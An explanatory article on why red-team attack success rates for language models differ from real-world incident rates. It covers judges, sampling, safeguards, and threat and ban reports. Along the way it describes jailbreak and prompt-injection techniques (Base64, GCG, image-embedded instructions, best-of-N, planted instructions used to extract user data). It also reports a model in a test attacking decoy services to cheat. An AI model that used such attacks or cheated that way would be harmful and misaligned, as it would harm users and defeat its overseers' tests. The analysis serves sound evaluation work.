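# Why red-team attack success rates differ from deployment incident rates

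## What attack success rates and incident rates each count

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures before someone hostile does. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, commonly red-team a new model before release. They often publish an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that worked. An incident rate is the number of harmful events that occur once customers have the system, for example per million conversations or per year. A model can have an attack success rate of 50% and an incident rate below one in a million.

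### Attackers, judges and safeguards

A red team can consist of people, programs, or both. Practitioners traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of attack a system was open to, but they increasingly use it to produce numbers, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Automation allows very large tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single reusable methods that work on nearly any forbidden request, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the model. Human experts and outside testers also looked for gaps.

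A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues treat most jailbreaks as transformations of a plainly harmful prompt. The user, acting as the attacker, might append an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the whole request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

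In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the AI system will read, such as a web page, hoping to redirect what the system does next. The victim is usually the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests in which the planted instructions were meant to cause data theft, data destruction, system compromise or unauthorized payments.

A judge then decides whether each attack worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule (such as checking whether the reply contains a certain phrase) or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the ideal criteria it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply broke company policy. The judge only approximates those criteria, often poorly, and its mistakes make the measured success rate less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains a small example.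 GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, where 1 would mean no violations. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Translating such text does not break OpenAI's policies.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a harmful request from producing a harmful result. They include refusal training, classifiers (programs that screen inputs or outputs for dangerous material), account bans, and the patching of known holes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer midway, scans that block unsafe outputs in some conversations, and automated systems that look for patterns across many conversations. In its jailbreak evaluation, OpenAI attacks the model directly, without most of these production safeguards. A "success" in that evaluation may therefore be a reply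 that no ChatGPT user would have received.

### Two fractions

Both rates are fractions, and they have neither the top nor the bottom in common.

| | Attack success rate | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Attacks that a judge counts as successful | Harmful events in the world |
| Denominator | Attacks that the tester chose to run | All use, most of it innocent |
| Who picks the cases | The red team | Whoever turns up |
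| System in question | Often the model with some safeguards off | The model with whatever safeguards are live that day |

Attack success rates differ from incident rates mostly because of the denominator. An attack success rate is the probability that an attack works, given that somebody attacks and that the attack is of the kind the tester selected. It doesn't measure how often anybody attacks.

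Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this by treating an attack success rate as an estimate of a hidden quantity, the attack success probability. That probability has a definite value only once a threat model specifies three things: the criteria for success, the distribution over attack goals (for example, how much of the test concerns malware and how much concerns fraud), and the attacker's resources, information and constraints. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different quantity, even if it goes by the same name.

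The paper draws a parallel with medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Readers take the two percentages as evidence about a wider population of patients, and they would reject the comparison if one group's survival had been counted at two years and the other's at three. The paper finds that this sort of mismatch is common when one attack success rate is compared with another. Comparing an attack success rate with an incident rate is even harder to justify. A trial enrols people who already have the disease. To predict how many residents of a town will die of it next year, we would need to know how many have it as well as the trial's survival figures.

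Testers define "share of attacks" differently. Some count single attempts, and others count goals, scoring a goal as achieved if any of several attempts at it works. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections from OpenAI's own automated attacker, counted per query, which is an attack success rate of 0.21%. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, the estimated rate was 8.5% across 15 attempts per scenario. The two tests also used different attacks, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong.

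### From one rate to the other

A short identity connects the two rates:

*incidents per unit of use = (base rate of attack × success per campaign × harm per success) + incidents with no attacker*

The base rate of attack is how often attacks occur in real use, measured here as campaigns begun per conversation, or per whatever unit the incident rate uses. A campaign is all the attempts that one attacker makes at one goal before succeeding or giving up. Success per campaign is the share of campaigns that get the system to do what the attacker wanted. Harm per success is the share of successful campaigns that end in a real harmful event. The last term covers accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files while tidying a folder.

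As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attack and that each campaign is confined to one conversation. A million conversations would then include 100 attacks. If half of them succeed and 1 success in 100 leads to harm, there would be 50 successes and 0.5 incidents. The attack success rate would be 50%, with one incident in every two million conversations.

The 50% attack success rate is a million times the incident rate of 0.5 in a million. The whole difference comes from the base rate (1 in 10,000) and the share of successes that cause harm (1 in 100), neither of which a red team measures when it reports its success rate.

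A second hypothetical system is far harder to break, with only 1 attack in 100 succeeding, but it guards something people badly want, and 1 conversation in 200 is an attack. A million conversations contain 5,000 attacks, of which 50 succeed. With the same harm per success as in the first system, those 50 successes produce 0.5 incidents. The first system's attack success rate is fifty times the second's, but their incident rates are equal. If each system also causes 2 incidents per million conversations with no attacker involved, a perfect defence against attacks would reduce its total from 2.5 to 2.

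The multiplication holds even if the factors are not independent, provided that success is measured among the campaigns that real attackers run, and harm among the successes of those campaigns. It stops holding when someone uses a success rate from a laboratory test as the middle factor, because the red team had its own goals, skills and patience, and quite possibly a version of the system with its classifiers off. At best, a published attack success rate is an estimate of one factor. That estimate is still useful because, if everything else stays the same, halving real attackers' success rate halves the harm they do.

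### OpenAI's caveat

OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks from difficult conversations modelled on real use, focusing on cases that its existing models were handling badly. Not all of them are attacks, but testers look for failures as they would in a red-team exercise. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

In the same card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on the hard harassment conversations, so roughly 18% of its replies broke the policy. OpenAI also took de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first rate is around 320 times the second, for the same model and type of content.

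The lower figure is uncertain because OpenAI calls the method behind it experimental and says it sometimes has significant biases. The figure counts replies that break a policy, whether or not they hurt anyone, so it isn't an incident rate. It also leaves out the other safeguards, which is why OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower still.

Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card forecast about 8.6 harassment turns per 100,000 for its flagship model, Sol, compared with the equivalent of 56 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had changed its simulation method so much in between that it does not regard the old estimates as comparable, which means the drop can't simply be attributed to the newer model. When OpenAI simulated both models the same way, it predicted about the same amount of disallowed content from each, and harassment was not among the categories with a statistically significant change.

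OpenAI used the same caveat, word for word, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the GPT-5.6 card in July and the GPT-6 Astra card in September. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses it twice, the second time for simulated conversations about mental health, and gives a similar warning about a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote those prompts specifically to get past GPT models, so the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on them do not represent how those models behave in real traffic.

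OpenAI is right that its worst numbers are untypical, because that follows from how it built the tests. But the estimates of how untypical they are come from OpenAI, which, like any developer, has an obvious interest in playing down its worst numbers.

### Airport screening in 2015

The same gap exists outside AI. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, a tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. ABC attributed the count to officials briefed on the inspector general's findings, so the figure rests on press reporting. If it is accurate, the attack success rate was 96%.

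US checkpoints were screening roughly 700 million passengers a year at the time. Between September 2001 and those tests, nobody had brought down an airliner with a weapon carried through one of them. The base rate of attack was so close to zero that multiplying it by even a 96% success rate gave an incident rate near zero. The government still reassigned the acting head of the screening agency within hours of the report.

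I would not push the parallel too far, partly because airport screening presumably deters some attackers who expect it to work. The base rate of attacks therefore depends partly on what people believe about the success rate. An attacker who fails at an airport also tends to get arrested, while someone whose jailbreak fails can usually rephrase it and try again. For these reasons, the rarity of attacks on aircraft is poor evidence that attacks on chatbots are rare.

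### Two ways to misread the numbers

An attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that succeed, so a high rate does not mean that harm is frequent. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of all conversations go wrong. Nor does it mean that half of all real attackers succeed, because the tester chose the attackers in the test.

The opposite mistake is to treat a low number of incidents as proof that a system is robust. This is harder to spot because the evidence comes from the real world. Suppose the owner of the first invented system sees no incidents in a million conversations. That record is only weak evidence of robustness. If incidents arise independently and only attackers cause them, a perfect system would always produce this record, but a system that half of all attacks defeat would still produce it about 61% of the time, and one that every attack defeats would produce it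 about 37% of the time.

More data helps only partly. The system that half of all attacks defeat would have less than a 1% chance of getting through ten million conversations without an incident, so a clean record of that length would be informative. But it would show only that the product of the three factors is small, which could be due to a strong defence or a shortage of attackers.

OpenAI applies similar caution to a test of GPT-6 Astra. The company gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted decoy targets nearby that offered a way to cheat. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI wrote that even a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, since the test involved only two planted services and one unusual kind of task. A model with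 a clean record in ordinary use may have faced hardly any of the deliberate pressure applied in this test, and that pressure can change suddenly. If somebody posts a working jailbreak on a popular forum and attacks become a hundred times as common, the first invented system's rate rises from 0.5 to 50 incidents per million conversations, with no change to the model.

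## Working out what a reported attack success rate measured

A published attack success rate can stand in for success per campaign only if the test resembled what real attackers do. A reader can check this by asking six questions in this order: which goals the testers chose, who or what attacked, how many attempts each goal got, how the testers combined those attempts, who judged the results, and which safeguards were on. Different answers can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, even when the model is the same.

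The questions correspond to parts of the threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. The threat model specifies a distribution of goals, which a test approximates with a list of prompts, and success criteria, which it approximates with a judge. The threat model also specifies the attackers' resources and constraints, including their methods and number of attempts. The rule for combining attempts determines which probability the final percentage estimates.

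### Which goals

A set of prompts meant to be harmful can include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Junjie Chu and colleagues had written to compare 17 jailbreak methods on 8 models. Chu's team wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories and intended every prompt to violate the usage policies of the large AI providers. Yet 31% to 52% of the prompts, depending on the model, "succeeded" without any jailbreak. In some categories, such as adult content, the share reached 80% to 94%.

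Those figures seem to be high because some of the prompts were requests for permitted content, rather than because the models were very unsafe. One adult-content prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is a question about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. A model can answer both without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies.

Chu's team also reported that jailbreaks worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts in that category with the policy that was probably in force. They found one whose answer would clearly violate it, seven borderline cases and two clear non-violations. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, without asking it to do so. Llama 3, one of Meta's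 openly released models, responded to a question about producing campaign posts with a request for more details. It refused the one prompt whose answer would have been a clear violation. A model that also refused that prompt but answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90%, even though seven of its answers would be borderline and two would clearly comply with the policy.

Sorting the cases into clear and borderline took judgement, and the people who did it were arguing a position. But they give their reasons for each prompt, so a sceptical reader can check them.

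The mix of goals affects the reported success rate even when every prompt is valid. Suppose 5% of attacks seeking malware and 60% of attacks seeking insults succeed against a model. A test split evenly between the two gives 32.5%, while a test with nine malware goals for every insult goal gives 10.5%. The gap between 5% and 60% also doesn't prove that the model guards against malware better, because the malware prompts may have been harder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another.

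If testers sample their goals from harmful requests that users actually send to a deployed system, the attack success rates show how often the system complies with each kind of request in real use. A list of goals drawn this way is by far the best kind for estimating incidents, but usually only the companies that run the systems can compile one, because they hold the conversations.

### Who or what attacked

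Many published rates come from programs that no ordinary user could run against a commercial chatbot. One well-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps swapping pieces of the string until the model becomes likely to start its answer by agreeing. It chooses the swaps using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. Computing gradients normally requires full access to the model.

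*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team found simpler methods often work as well or better. In one example, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions onto an image. The paper also notes that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than the strings GCG produces. A low success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence that someone using an image editor would also fail.

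An attacker who has a copy of the model can use stronger methods than prompting. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that a realistic test of such an attacker should allow fine-tuning (further training), because a few rounds are generally enough to break a model's safeguards. Testing openly downloadable models with prompts alone understates what these attackers can do.

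An attack success rate also depends on whether the attackers could adapt. A fixed set of known attacks tests whether old methods still work, and the developer may have trained the model against those methods. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular defences. It regards competitions in which people try to break real models and defences as a way to narrow the gap between tests and real attacks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the prompt injection section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI gives the result as a robustness score, where higher is better, so a reader has to convert it before comparing it with an attack success rate.

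Some people in a red-team exercise may not be acting as attackers. Microsoft's team plays scammers, but also ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Those accidental failures belong with the incidents that have no attacker, and a single percentage that pools them with attacks doesn't give the rate for either group.

### How many attempts

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called generation exploitation. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as temperature, which sets how random the choice is. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

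Chouldechova and colleagues went back to the experimental set-up. For each request, Huang's team had sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 responses in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge ruled on that one. For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of optimization and then generated one response per request. The figure of 0.89 is therefore roughly the chance that at least one response in 392 succeeds, while 0.31 is the chance that a single response does. (It is only roughly so because the scoring model and the judge could disagree, but Chouldechova's team found that this made a modest difference.)

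If each response has probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* responses is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten responses, 39.5% with fifty, and 98% with 392. So generation exploitation could have scored 0.89 even if any single response had a very small chance of success. We can't tell from these two scores which attack is better. A fairer test would have given GCG credit for the best of 392 of its 500 strings.

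Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sampling 50 responses to each of Chu's 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, with no jailbreak added. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu's comparison had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the gap between them means little. Both also include the questions about dating apps, so 83% is a poor estimate of how often the model did anything dangerous. But repetition alone nearly matched the best method, so anyone who presents a new jailbreak using best-of-k scores should first show that it outperforms repeating the original prompts.

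The same measurement problem affects any model that can answer the same request differently on different tries, though these results come from old models and don't show how well a current one resists attack. The problem also appears in current figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from one benchmark for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the figure within 15 attempts was 2.0%. Someone who compared Sol's single-attempt 3.1% with Opus 5's 15-attempt 2.0% would think the two models were fairly close, but within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded ten times as often against Sol.

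### How the testers combined the attempts

The formula above converts a one-shot rate into a best-of-k rate for a single goal. It can't reliably convert an average over many goals, because attacks succeed more often on some goals than on others. Suppose two models each have a one-shot rate of 20%. With the first, attacks always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, so its rate over 49 attempts is still 20%. With the second, each attempt has a 20% chance of success whatever the goal, so its rate over 49 attempts is above 99.99%.

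Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 13B Chat. The one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 across most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but they also gave requests that had almost never succeeded a small chance on each try, which can add up to a large chance over 49 tries.

According to VentureBeat, prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, with safeguards off. If every attempt in every scenario had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Either some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or the attempts must have been so similar that after one failed, the next was likely to fail too.

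The same raw results can produce different attack success rates, depending on how the attempts are combined. Suppose a tester tries 10 jailbreak templates on each of 100 goals, with one response per attempt. Of the 1,000 attempts, 60 succeed, spread over 40 goals, and the best single template works on 15 goals. The tester could truthfully report a success rate of 6% of attempts, 15% of goals using the best template, or 40% of goals using any template.

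| What the tester counts | Rate | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 60 of 1,000, or 6% | How often one attempt works |
| Goals reached by the best template | 15 of 100, or 15% | How far one reusable method gets |
| Goals reached by any template | 40 of 100, or 40% | How often at least one of ten methods works |

The label "Top-1" doesn't show which rate was measured, because published papers have used it for both kinds of figure, the 15% and the 40%. If the tester picked the best template using the same 100 goals, the 15% is probably too high, since part of that template's lead may be luck. Testing it on new goals would give a fairer figure.

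The per-attempt rate has its own weakness, which Wang and colleagues illustrate. A red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1%, though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. A single success is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a vulnerability exists.

A campaign can include many attempts, so a success rate per goal is closer to the success rate per campaign than a rate per attempt is. The per-goal rate approximates the per-campaign rate only if the test allowed about as many attempts as real attackers make, a number discussed in a later section.

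### Who judged

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine failures that the judge counts as successes anyway. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the rate a tester observes and the true one:

*observed rate = (TPR × true rate) + (FPR × (1 − true rate))*

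Turning this round gives a correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)*

Suppose a test reports a 10% success rate, and its judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.08. The true success rate is (0.10 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08), or about 2.4%. In 1,000 attempts, about 24 succeeded, and the judge flagged 22 of them. It also flagged 78 of the 976 failures. About 78 of the 100 reported successes are therefore false positives, even though the judge correctly classifies about nine in ten successes and nine in ten failures.

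*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction whenever a language model is the judge. It shows that raw scores from an imperfect judge are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the judge in the example, the scores switch from too high to too low at a true rate of 44%. The true rate for a well-defended model is usually far below that, so this judge would make the model look worse than it is.

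Judge errors can also make the reported rate too low. If a developer reports a 0.5% success rate, its judge can't have an FPR much above 0.5%, because false alarms alone would have pushed the figure higher. But a judge that misses half of the successful attacks would turn a true rate of 1% into 0.5%, and readers couldn't detect this from the reported rate alone.

To use the correction, testers need to measure the TPR and FPR on a sample of responses labelled by people. Small errors in the measured FPR can change the result substantially. If the FPR in the example were 6% instead of 8%, the true rate would be 4.8%, and if it were 10%, the true rate would be zero. A tester who found 16 false alarms in 200 harmless responses could not rule out an FPR anywhere from about 5% to 13%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 6%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for confidence intervals that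 includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled responses are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That would be adequate for a rate near 50% but too wide to be much use for a rate near 2%.

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies mistakes when the judge is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used exam questions, not attacks, to test what happens when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. For one judge marking biology answers, TPR − FPR was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In that subject, sharing the measurement between models could confidently rank the better model below the worse one.

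We have good reason to expect this in red teaming too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of jailbreaks in which success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, they were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a much larger check, with five attacks on four open models and human labels for 6,642 responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four commonly used judges did little better than guessing. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result measures the judges' accuracy on hard cases and greatly understates their accuracy on a whole test. A more informative result is that only 1,437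 of the 6,642 flagged responses, about 22%, were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear.) The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whether or not the content would have worked, so the figure doesn't measure how useful a success would be to an attacker.

Repeated attempts magnify the effect of judge error. The researchers' best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. In one case, correcting for false alarms moved this attack from the highest success rate of those compared to the lowest. Even if a judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses, at random, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 98% of goals when each goal gets 392 responses. Testers therefore can't apply error rates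 for single responses directly to a best-of-k score.

Using several judges doesn't solve this, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* also documents requests on which nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. It helps to collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. The best check is for people to read a sample of the test's responses, including some that the judge marked harmless.

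### Which safeguards were on

Wang and colleagues distinguish a model, a product and a system. The model is the trained network. The product is an application built on it, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The system is the product together with its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineers who fix vulnerabilities, and the users. Many published attack success rates describe models rather than the systems in which incidents happen.

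Safeguards can reduce attack success rates by very different amounts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent, which reads and acts on web pages for a user. Safeguards cut the share of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical system described earlier, they reduced the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. These reductions differ too much to support a general rule for how much to take off a bare-model rate. They don't show that the safeguards improved between versions, because the two results come from different models and different ways of counting. Success rates also depend on the product. In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack on Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts without safeguards.

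Some safeguards only act over time. A classifier can block a single response, but an operator bans an account after seeing a pattern and patches a hole after learning that someone has found it. A test that uses separate conversations and accounts the operator has agreed to leave alone doesn't measure the effect of bans or patches. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker on a commercial model has a limited number of queries. Someone who sends 392 openly harmful requests from one account gives the operator 392 chances to notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries kept getting accounts suspended.

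A finished product can be more vulnerable than its bare model, even with safeguards, so the bare-model rate is not necessarily a ceiling. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on a model alone may fail against the product, but they point out that the product also has databases, input filters and other parts with weaknesses of their own. In one operation, Microsoft's team used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Nobody could have predicted this attack from the attack success rate for the model alone.

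Safeguards can also overlap. If a model refuses 90% of attacks and a classifier blocks 90%, 1% get through when the two fail independently, but 10% get through when they catch exactly the same attacks. Multiplying separately measured failure rates can therefore make a system look ten times safer than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and together, which would reveal the overlap.

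### What a report has to state

In the papers they reviewed, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate were frequently ambiguous, and that the published code often left out the calculation. Readers can seldom repair this afterwards unless the testers logged their results in great detail. Before anyone uses a rate to estimate incidents, its report should state:

- the goals, where they came from, and which policy a successful response would break;
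- who or what attacked, with what access to the model, and whether the attackers could adapt to its defences;
- how many attempts each goal got, and whether the testers stopped at the first success;
- whether the percentage counts attempts or goals, with the rule for combining attempts and preferably the results for each goal;
- who or what judged, with a TPR and FPR that people measured on responses from the same model under the same attack;
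- the version of the model or product, which safeguards were on, and whether bans and patches could take effect during the test.

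## Estimating how many users attack

The base rate of attack usually moves an estimate of incidents more than any other factor, because a red-team result puts no limit on it. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if a red team succeeds in 10% of its campaigns, real attackers can do at most ten times better. But an analyst who knows nothing about a system's users may have no reason to prefer a base rate of 1 in 100 conversations to 1 in a million, and those two figures give incident rates 10,000 times apart. (For rare catastrophes, the harm that follows a success can be just as uncertain.)

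Developers also publish very little about how many users attack. Usually only the company that runs a system can count the attacks on it, and publishing the count could alarm customers or show attackers how much the company misses. OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies, and Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts, but neither the case studies nor the totals include the number of users, which a reader would need to calculate a rate.

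### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about malicious use into three stages.

- Plausibility: can anyone use the system for a given malicious purpose at all? Red teaming is the usual method.
- Performance: how well does the system serve that purpose? Researchers measure its reliability, cost and ease of use, and compare it with the other tools an attacker could choose.
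- Observed use: do people use the system this way in practice? The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, outside investigations and databases of incidents.

One example is a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This showed that such misuse was plausible. But the exercise didn't compare the chatbot with a search engine, so it was poor evidence of performance, and it gave no evidence of how many people outside the classroom were trying to do the same.

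An attack success rate belongs to the first stage, or to the second if the testers designed the test well. The base rate belongs to the third, where Goldstein and Sastry ask what the misuse consists of, who is doing it, and how often. Predictions made before release can be wrong about all of these. In the 1980s, for example, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

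A model's performance somewhat affects the base rate of attackers, since they have little reason to adopt a tool that is no better than the ones they have. Performance can therefore justify raising or lowering an estimate of how many users will attack, but it isn't enough to produce that estimate.

### Threat reports

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop malware, which was the most common way of preparing an attack.

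The resulting figure of 67% is a share of the accounts examined. The researchers picked accounts whose activity was detailed enough to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the 832 accounts as "just a subset" of those the company banned in the period. The selection probably favours busy accounts and the kinds of activity that Anthropic's detectors recognize. It would have excluded someone who asked two careful questions, because that would have left too little activity to map.

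We can't calculate a base rate from the 832 without knowing what fraction of all malicious accounts the sample contains and how many accounts there were in total. Both are unknown, so the table uses invented values.

| | Sample holds half of all malicious accounts | Sample holds 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million accounts in total | 1 in 6,000 is malicious | 1 in 120 |
| 100 million accounts in total | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

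The highest of these base rates is 500 times the lowest, and the 832 accounts are compatible with all of them.

Other percentages from the same analysis have the same limitation. For example, 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the same share of innocent accounts might use it, so the figure doesn't show that Claude Code users are especially likely to attack. The share of accounts that the researchers scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but this could have happened whether the number of attackers rose or fell. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

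OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. A network may be one programmer with several accounts or a whole scam centre. One case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men to "a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer" (a customer that connects its own software to the model). Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two more clusters, again without giving the number of accounts. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI also withheld the number of accounts when it announced bans on Russian and Iranian operations in October 2026.

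The numerator is the number of cases that investigators found, finished investigating and chose to publish, and there is no denominator. A larger team of investigators would presumably publish more cases even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Adding totals from different companies can also count the same actor twice. For example, OpenAI found that an operation exposed by Anthropic came from the same actor as one OpenAI had already banned.

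OpenAI's 2025 report gives one figure about frequency, an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to commit them. OpenAI must have estimated both quantities to produce that ratio, but it published neither. The ratio could be the same whether scammers account for 1 conversation in 100 or 1 in a million.

The case studies are more useful for learning what real campaigns look like. OpenAI describes much of the activity as a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text or modifying code. In the cyber cases, its models consistently refused openly malicious requests. The users mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many real campaigns therefore involve no jailbreak, so a red team's jailbreak success rate doesn't apply to them. An analyst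 who includes these campaigns in the base rate needs a separate success rate for them.

### Ban counts

Anthropic's totals for all banned accounts are far larger. Its transparency page lists 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The August 2025 edition (Anthropic, 2025) covers the first half of 2025, and the February 2025 edition (Anthropic, 2025) covers the end of 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
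|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

These totals include too much to serve as a count of attackers. In the latest edition, Anthropic's grounds for action include misuse and breaches of its terms of service and supported regions policy. Someone who logs in from an unsupported country to get help with homework could lose an account. One person can also lose many accounts. OpenAI linked one set of malware accounts to a single Russian-speaking operator, and anyone who returns under a new name after a ban can be counted again.

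The totals also leave out every attacker Anthropic didn't catch. One of these two errors raises the count and the other lowers it, and nobody outside the company knows the size of either, so a ban count isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on the number of attackers.

The appeals don't show how many bans were mistaken. In the latest period, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals, but it received only about one appeal for every 28 bans. Wrongly banned users may be more likely than others to appeal, or they may give up and switch to a competitor.

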